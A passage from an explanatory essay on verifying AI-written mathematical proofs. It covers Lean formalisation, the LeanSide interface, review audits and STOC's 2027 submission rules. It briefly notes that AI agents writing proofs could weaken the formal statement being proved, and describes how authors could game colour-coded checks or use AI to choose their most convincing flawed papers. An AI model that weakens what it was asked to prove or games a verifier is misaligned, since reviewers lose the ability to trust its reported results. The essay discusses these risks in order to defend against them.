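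*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a more systematic solution for security software. Each proof comes with a list of everything a reader still has to trust, including every placeholder and added assumption. A program compares the list with the code and rejects the proof if they differ. After independent review, the system locks the formal statement so that the AI agents writing the proof can't weaken it. Philipp acknowledges that this protects a wrong statement just as well as a right one. When he planted defects to test the system, its verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools enforcing the surrounding rules had six gaps, which he then fixed. As in the LongCat case, the weaknesses were outside the proof checker.

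Even a faithful formal statement may be narrower than what people say about it. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between the statement Lean checked, the theorem in the manuscript, and the achievement the announcement describes. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a Lean-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* notes that most people who talk about "the Navier–Stokes problem" mean the version without such a force. A reader who saw only the headline could therefore wrongly assume that the proof covers that version.

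### Matching formal steps to written ones

Comparing two theorem statements is manageable, but to check whether a written argument is sound, a referee has to match the Lean code to the text step by step. *LeanSide* describes an interface that does this matching for undergraduates. Its developers wanted students to see whether the system had interpreted their reasoning correctly before trusting its verdict.

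1. A student types a proof or uploads a photo of a handwritten one.
2. Language models split the proof into small statements and translate them into Lean.
3. The system translates the Lean version back into ordinary language and displays it when the student clicks on the corresponding step.
4. Verified claims are marked green. Claims that fail are marked yellow, with an explanation.

The system also highlights ambiguous references and shows the meaning it used for each. This could help readers catch the trick of using "opposites" in two senses, because they might see "opposite signs" beside one step and "d and −d" beside another.

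LeanSide's developers studied 23 participants alongside a classroom deployment. They looked at how students used the feedback to revise their own proofs, which is a different task from finding a flaw in someone else's. The study therefore does not show whether referees would catch more flaws with such an interface. The system's false alarms on correct proofs are also a concern.

An author trying to pass review could exploit the colours. LeanSide marks every assumption green, because students may introduce assumptions freely. If the author rewrote step 2 of the running example as "Assume all elements of S have the same sign", it would turn green, but the proof would then cover only some of the sets in the theorem. To catch this, the system or the reader would have to check that the argument still proved the original statement. A separate colour for assumptions would make the change easier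 to see.

### When the reviewer is wrong

Reviews contain errors too. In Sienicki and Sienicki's audit of the ten August results, an early review objected to a lemma about repeated quantum games because one of its conditions seemed to have the wrong sign. The condition concerned the average probability of losing a round, written as the symbol for winning with a bar over it. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the reviewer saw the probability of winning. The objection was plausible for the altered formula, which might even have had a counterexample. It was withdrawn in the audit after someone checked the typeset manuscript.

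Any AI checker that reads extracted text can make this mistake, and rerunning it on the same file can repeat the mistake. Comparing an objection with the original document takes a minute and is especially worthwhile when the objection depends on a sign, a bar or an index.

The audit is much weaker evidence that the ten results are right. It found no confirmed error in any of the main theorems, but the 18 reports it draws on come from the Sienickis' own project, and three of the ten chapters have only one report. The reports also vary greatly in depth, with some reviewers working through individual lemmas and others looking mainly at the overall structure or the writing.

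The audit has a useful label for such partial checks. Alongside "confirmed error", "unresolved gap" and "omission that a reader can fill", it uses "verification incomplete" when the review was not deep enough for a verdict either way. For one chapter, the two reports found no error, but one asked for minor revisions and the other for major revisions because several analytic arguments were too compressed to check. Sienicki and Sienicki recorded the chapter as incompletely verified instead of averaging the two opinions.

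Later research can sometimes confirm a result without anyone checking the original proof. One of the August theorems showed that a standard problem, finding the point in a grid closest to a target, is hard to solve even approximately. A later paper by Song proved that the problem remains hard even if a much looser approximation is allowed, which implies the original result if the definitions and assumptions match.

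Another August result refuted Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says roughly that certain groups are determined by algebras built from them. OpenAI's model found infinitely many different groups with the same algebra. Zhou independently found two such groups, which is enough to refute the conjecture but doesn't confirm the infinite family.

### Asking authors to explain

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its submission rules for 2027. Each author may submit at most five papers, submissions are public, and every paper needs a video of an author explaining the work. Often nobody has looked at a mass-produced paper before it is submitted, and the video gives at least one author a reason to do so.

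A spoken explanation can show whether the author knows the main idea, where the difficulty lies and why the theorem needs its assumptions. In the running example, the author would have to explain why a set with no opposite pair has elements of only one sign, and might find the counterexample {1, −2} while looking for an illustration.

But an author who sincerely believes a false step will explain it with confidence. A short talk also can't cover every line of a long proof, and may skip a flawed one. A person can have a correct proof without being able to explain it. Padhi, who had taken one course in calculus, might have struggled to explain the combinatorics proofs that Claude wrote, whether or not they were sound.

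An author can also rehearse a video from an AI-written script. Live questions are harder to prepare for, especially specific ones such as "Where does the proof use the fact that the elements are integers?" or "What happens to step 2 if S is {1, −2}?" But they take up expert time, so a conference might save them for papers whose proofs are hard to check in any other way.

The limit on submissions makes it harder to get a flawed paper accepted by submitting many. If reviewers make independent mistakes at the earlier rate of 5%, cutting an author's flawed submissions from 50 to five lowers the chance that at least one is accepted from 92% to 23%. An author could still write 50 papers and use an AI checker to pick the five most convincing, and five authors working together could submit 25. Public submissions make both tactics riskier for authors, because anyone can look for the flaws and the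 authors' names stay on the papers.
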